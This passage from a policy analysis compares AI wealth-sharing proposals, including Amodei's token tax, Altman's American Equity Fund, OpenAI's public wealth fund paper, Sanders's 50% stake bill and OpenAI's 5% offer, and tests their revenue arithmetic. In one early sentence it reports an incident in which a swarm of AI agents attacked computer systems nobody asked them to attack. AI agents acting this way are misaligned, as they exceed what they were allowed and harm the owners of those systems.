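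Amodei also expects fast growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity. The framework is more cautious, since growth helps the Treasury only if the government taxes the people who receive the gains. His essay relies on incentives to slow job losses and does not include the framework's rules on the pace of displacement. He considers people's need for meaning and purpose "ultimately more important" than their need for income, but doesn't think policy can address it directly.

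In the autumn, Amodei began to call for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but he was convinced mainly by AI's growing ability to build its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, none of them about employment: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside AI companies, limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier.

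According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, Amodei said in early December that risks to employment could affect how fast AI is introduced in the United States, and he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. The brief report does not make clear whether he was recommending slower deployment or predicting that public alarm would force it.

Slower development would delay some displacement, but companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have. Only rules on deployment, like those in Tier 2, would address that.

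### What a token tax would raise

A token tax is a levy on the use of AI models, measured by revenue, computing power or tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Amodei suggested one in his May 2025 interview with Axios. The government would receive "perhaps 3%" of the revenue an AI company made each time someone used its model, and would redistribute the money. He noted that the tax was not in his economic interest.

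Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that rate, a 3% tax on its revenue of $68 billion a year would raise about $2 billion. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put 10 million more people out of work, and the tax would provide about $200 a year for each of them. The table compares this with what the same rate would raise from broader tax bases in an economy of about $31 trillion.

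| What the government taxes at 3% | Size per year | Revenue per year | For each of 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $68 billion | $2 billion | $200 |
| AI revenue ten times as large | $680 billion | $20 billion | $2,000 |
| All income from capital (about 40% of GDP) | $12.4 trillion | $370 billion | $37,000 |
| All consumer spending (about two-thirds of GDP) | $21 trillion | $630 billion | $63,000 |

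The last two rows are upper limits because much of the income from capital only replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and most countries exempt some goods from consumption taxes. Still, a low tax rate on either base could support 10 million people, while a token tax at today's revenues could not.

Axios reported that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI's power grows rapidly. At 3%, the tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if AI companies had $33 trillion in annual revenue, which is more than the US economy produces now. Even raising $1 trillion over ten years would require average revenue of about $3.3 trillion a year, almost 50 times Anthropic's current rate. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so a large increase is possible, but a plan for 2030 shouldn't depend on it.

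The case for taxing capital gets stronger as AI displaces more people. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario at about $44.4 trillion by 2030, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. If labor's share falls to 45%, workers earn about $20 trillion in total, roughly what they would have earned without AI at the usual 60%. Nearly all of the extra $11 trillion goes to the owners of capital. A 3% tax on capital income would then raise up to $730 billion. A consumption tax would also collect more as the economy grew, but unemployed people would have to pay it too.

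The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a left-leaning research group, suggests a token tax to slow the use of AI. That conflicts with Amodei's aim of raising money, because the more a tax discourages AI use, the less it raises. In Anthropic's October 2025 paper, Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood favored a token tax only while people account for most consumption. If AI systems became major consumers of resources, they thought a tax on computing hardware might work better, though it would distort investment.

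The 3% tax would have cost Anthropic about $510 million in the third quarter. The company already had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so a tax on profits would have cost it nothing.

### What other groups would do first

Brookings credits Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework, but notes that big technology companies have become much more eager to be associated with solutions. Brookings recommends combining measures to slow automation with stronger safety nets, broader ownership of AI wealth, and "steers" that influence how employers use AI and which careers people choose. When awarding contracts, for example, the government could favor companies that use AI to help workers. Brookings also recommends recruiting and training millions of people for fields such as nursing and the building trades.

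Anthropic also cites shortages in health care and teaching, but reserves a large public investment in these fields for Tier 3. The delay is hard to justify, because hospitals need nurses even when unemployment is 4%, and training them takes years.

The Economic Policy Institute disagrees with Anthropic's diagnosis. In a May 2026 discussion, its economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer said their level of alarm about AI was "pretty low". They argued that technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policy determines who gets the gains. They said the best way to protect workers is to give them more bargaining power through easier union organizing, better social insurance and sustained low unemployment.

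Anthropic's framework has no proposal to strengthen unions, a serious gap in a plan for managing how employers introduce AI, because unions can negotiate the terms before anyone loses a job. Hollywood screenwriters, for example, won limits on AI in 2023 after a long strike. But just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

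Bargaining power also depends on employers needing workers. If AI can substitute for labor in general, a threat to strike will lose much of its force. Bivens and Zipperer accept a version of this point. When asked what to do if they were wrong and AI caused unprecedented job losses, they said the owners of AI would get the benefits while everyone else lost, so "ownership has to be redistributed".

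## Altman's and OpenAI's plans for public ownership of AI wealth

Altman (2021) had reached the same conclusion about ownership five years earlier in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He predicted that software would do more and more of people's work and that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero, shifting income from workers to people who own companies and land. Taxing wages would then do little to reduce inequality, so he wanted to tax companies and land instead and give every adult citizen shares.

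The title of Altman's essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", refers to the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman imagined housing, education, food and clothing getting cheaper at that pace, because labor makes up much of their cost. Unlike Dario Amodei, he was confident that people would find new jobs, though he thought many of those jobs would produce little economic value as we now measure it. Two founders of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, read drafts of the essay.

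### The American Equity Fund

Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Every year, companies above a certain value would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of the land's value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment from the fund, partly in dollars and partly in shares, to use however they liked.

Altman preferred a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also thought that citizens who owned shares would want the companies to do well. A tax paid in shares also works on a company with no profits, such as OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, according to CFO Dive, so the tax would have cost the company about $21 billion in shares that year. Its revenue in 2025 was only $13 billion, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s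 policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*.

To stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax, Altman would tax them according to how much of their revenue came from America. Private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could postpone payment for a few years, but would eventually have to pay in cash if they stayed private. He would forbid people to sell or borrow against their future payments. He saw a larger problem in the incentive for companies to pay shareholders instead of investing in growth, and he offered no solution to it.

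He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates, so that voters could not keep voting themselves more money. The land tax would probably need another amendment, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a federal land tax among the states by population, which rules out a uniform national rate.

### How Altman got to $13,500

Altman estimated that after ten years the fund would pay each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year. That comes to about $3.4 trillion, which a 2.5% tax can raise only from property worth about $135 trillion. He began with $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and took off 15% because the new taxes would make them less attractive to own:

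($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 = $136 trillion

If company and land values did not double in ten years, each adult would get about $6,800. Doubling in that time requires growth of about 7% a year. Altman said company values had grown at that rate on average over the past century, but he conceded that land values had risen more slowly. His estimate also included the value of all American companies, although he meant to tax only those above a certain size.

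The assumed 15% fall in prices is probably too small. If a plot of land brings in $5,000 a year in rent and sells for $100,000, its return is 5%. If the owner must pay 2.5% of the land's value in tax each year, a buyer who still wants a 5% return will offer only about $67,000, a third less, because the rent now has to cover both the return and the tax. If all land and shares fell that much, the yearly payment would be about $10,700. That is still a lot of money, and Altman expected it to buy more as goods and services became cheaper.

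Altman would phase in the taxes, reaching the full 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% after the law passed. That would take about 14 years at 3% annual growth, or just over four at the 10% that Amodei has imagined. The fund would therefore become large only if AI had made the country much richer. Anthropic's triggers are tied to unemployment instead. If AI displaced many workers without adding much growth, Altman's payments would stay small while people needed them.

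### The cash experiment

Altman also helped pay for a large trial of regular cash payments. His nonprofit, OpenResearch, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty level. Its *Unconditional Cash Study* gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month from 2020 to 2023. The other 2,000 got $50 a month, for comparison. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto, where one of the lead researchers works.

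The people who got $1,000 spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group. The largest increases were $67 for food, $52 for rent and $50 for transportation (Allwork.Space, 2024). Recipients were also 2% less likely to have a job and worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, according to Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less*. At $15 an hour, the shorter hours would reduce a person's pay by about $85 a month, so the payments still left people much better off.

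Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these improvements faded in the second and third, according to a passage from the study quoted by Futurism. OpenResearch concluded in its summary that cash alone cannot solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

Participants in the study received $12,000 a year, close to the $13,500 that Altman's fund would pay. The study is good evidence that poor people who get cash for three years mostly keep working. But it did not test UBI, which would go to everyone and not end. The recipients knew they would need a job again in 2023, and there were too few of them for the payments to affect local wages or rents. The study also cannot show how people would live on $12,000 a year if AI had left them without jobs.

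### From cash to shares and computing power

Altman supported shared ownership before the cash study disappointed him. His earlier essay *American Equity* proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of GDP, with the total starting small and rising to 10 to 20%. With today's GDP of about $31 trillion, the full share would be roughly $12,000 to $25,000 each.

In May 2024, two months before the study's results came out, Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than UBI. Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs an advanced AI model, and could use, sell or give away that share.

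Computing power is an awkward substitute for income. A displaced bookkeeper can't pay rent with it unless she sells her share, and the price might fall quickly. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed amount of it loses about 97% of its value in ten years. A fixed percentage of all computing power would hold its value better, because the total is growing. The plan would also make every citizen a customer or supplier of companies like Altman's.

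By March 2026, Altman sounded less sure of any solution, saying "I don't think anyone knows what to do" (Fortune, 2026). He said that capitalism had depended on a rough balance of power between labor and capital, and that this balance changes if people can't outwork a computer chip.

### OpenAI's paper of April 2026

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper whose proposals it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". In it, the company warns of job losses, which it had ignored in its 2025 Economic Blueprint, and of the risk that the gains from AI go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

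The main proposal is a public wealth fund, an investment fund whose returns go to citizens. It would buy long-term assets in AI companies and the many other firms that use AI. That would spread the risk, since the firms that gain most from a technology are often not the ones that sell it. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels supported the idea because the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares, which means few others would benefit directly if AI raised share prices.

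OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's money would come from. It also did not specify the fund's size, the yearly payment or who would vote its shares. Gardels named Altman's 2.5% tax as the source of the money. Altman had suggested that rate when OpenAI was far smaller, and by the time OpenAI left it out, the tax would have cost the company $21 billion a year.

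The tax proposals are just as vague and set no rates. Payroll taxes on wages pay for most of Social Security, so the program would lose revenue if AI reduced total wages. OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on taxing capital, through higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns". It also suggested taxes "related to automated labor", with credits for firms that keep and retrain workers. A tax on automated labor would be especially hard to write, because officials would have to decide whether software had replaced workers or only helped them.

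OpenAI goes further than Anthropic on emergency aid. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* describes OpenAI's proposed package of more flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash assistance and training vouchers, all of which would start automatically when certain indicators crossed set thresholds and end when conditions improved. Anthropic wants only unemployment benefits to work that way. A law would have to specify the thresholds as well as the automatic start. Anthropic has published its thresholds, while OpenAI has left its own for others to choose.

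OpenAI also wants employers and unions to try a four-day, 32-hour week with no cut in pay. If output doesn't fall, the shorter week would become permanent or workers could bank the time off. To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, workers must produce 25% more per hour. A firm whose workers achieved that could instead lay off a fifth of them and keep the savings, so most employers would need a reason to choose the shorter week. OpenAI would also give employees a formal say in how their workplace uses AI, which might give employers that reason, but it did not propose making either measure compulsory.

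OpenAI suggested that people who lost jobs to AI could move into childcare, elder care, teaching and health care. It also proposed a "family benefit" that would recognize unpaid care as valuable work, but did not specify an amount.

To develop these ideas, the company offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. By June it had received more than 400 responses. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has since committed an initial $250 million to measuring AI's effects, helping workers and testing ways to share wealth, including public funds and access to computing power. Siddarth and Zaremba announced the commitment in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* and suggested that tax rates or dividends could adjust automatically to changes in labor's share of income, a link that Anthropic's triggers lack.

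### Sanders, Trump and the 5% offer

By June 2026, politicians in both parties wanted the public to own part of the AI industry. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them. Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but there was no legal mechanism for this plan. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported a public stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware. Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the gains arrive, which is also the idea behind Anthropic's capital accounts.

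On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, introduced a bill to take half of the largest AI companies into public ownership. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public would get a half share in only those operations.

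Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. A seven-person commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

Two weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Altman wanted every leading AI company to give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). The gift would supply the starting money, whose source the April paper had left open.

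OpenAI had been discussing donating a 1 to 5% stake with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Sanders's bill therefore cannot have been the original reason for the offer, though the timing makes the offer look like a cheap alternative to the bill.

### How much each plan would pay

Sanders expects his fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion. That is just over $1,000 a year for each of about 340 million Americans. A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6. The table also shows what would happen if every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, as Altman suggested for the leading companies.

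| Plan | Total payout per year | Each person's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund, after ten years | $3.4 trillion | $13,500 (adults only) |
| Sanders's 50% of the largest AI companies | $350 billion | $1,000 |
| 5% of the same companies | $35 billion | $100 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $2.1 billion | $6 |

OpenAI would have to be worth $136 trillion for a 5% stake in it to pay everyone $1,000, which happens to be the value Altman's essay gave for all American companies and land after ten years of growth. The tax he proposed in 2021 would have collected 5% of OpenAI in about two years and continued after that, whereas the company would give its 5% only once.

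Sanders's $1,000 payment is uncertain too. Half of OpenAI is worth $426 billion, so paying out 5% a year would take $21 billion, well above the company's 2025 revenue. Young companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay citizens. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, it would have about 60% of them left after ten years. The payments would be sustainable only if the shares gained value at least as fast as the fund sold them.

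Most of the $7 trillion would also have to come from other companies, because half of OpenAI would account for only 6% of it. Many of the larger companies would first have to separate their AI businesses from the rest, and nobody knows what those businesses would be worth on their own. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. But the public would own half, so payments to the public would also shrink.

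Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, told Quartz that OpenAI assumes AI will create "a ton of wealth" when today "it's spending a ton of wealth". Supporters of a public stake can answer that shares are cheapest before the wealth arrives. But this argument holds only if the public can keep its shares, which is hard to do while also sending out $1,000 checks from the first year.

### Whether the proposals are a substitute for regulation

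The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". They suspect that grand ideas about wealth funds distract from rules that would bind the company now. OpenAI's record gives them some support, since in its 2025 Blueprint the company asked for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary testing. The April paper does call for audits of the most powerful models and a system for reporting dangerous incidents. However, the audits would cover only a few companies, and the paper is a call for discussion that doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

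The paper was also good publicity for OpenAI, which released it a week after raising $122 billion, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Unlike the paper, a gift of 5% would cost the existing shareholders $42.6 billion. By July, AI companies faced scrutiny in Washington over misuse of their models and who would benefit from their huge valuations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI could hope for political goodwill in return for the stake. But if the gift came with no conditions, the public would have the shares whatever OpenAI's motive.

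Futurism complained that OpenAI wants to tie people's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts "instead of expanding tested programs" like UBI and unemployment insurance. That is unfair to the paper, which proposes expanding unemployment benefits and spreading the fund's investments beyond AI companies. The criticism applies better to the 5% offer, because a fund that held only AI shares could collapse along with the industry. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) doubted that the government could allocate billions of dollars to the benefit of all Americans. Sending everyone an equal check would avoid much of that problem, because officials would not choose who gets the money.

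The most serious objection is that the government would regulate OpenAI less strictly if it owned part of it. Abdullahi (2026) raised this conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5% stake and about $43 billion on a 50% stake. One reply is that the government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so a 5% stake would add only modestly to its interest in their success. But corporate tax applies to every company, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favor it over Anthropic or Google when they write rules or award contracts. Equal stakes in all the leading companies, as Altman proposed, would remove that bias, but the government would still be reluctant to slow the industry as a whole.

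Supporters of Sanders's bill think ownership could make oversight stricter. An LPE Project commentary by the people who devised the tax behind the bill argues that shares would give the public "a voice inside" the largest AI companies. A commission with half the votes could stop a dangerous product faster than Congress could pass a law. But it could also do what a president wanted, or protect the payments that voters had come to expect. Many people might oppose a safety rule that threatened a payment of $1,000 a year, though few would for $6. A fund without votes, run separately from the agencies that regulate AI, would be less open to political pressure, but it would lack the control that Sanders wants.
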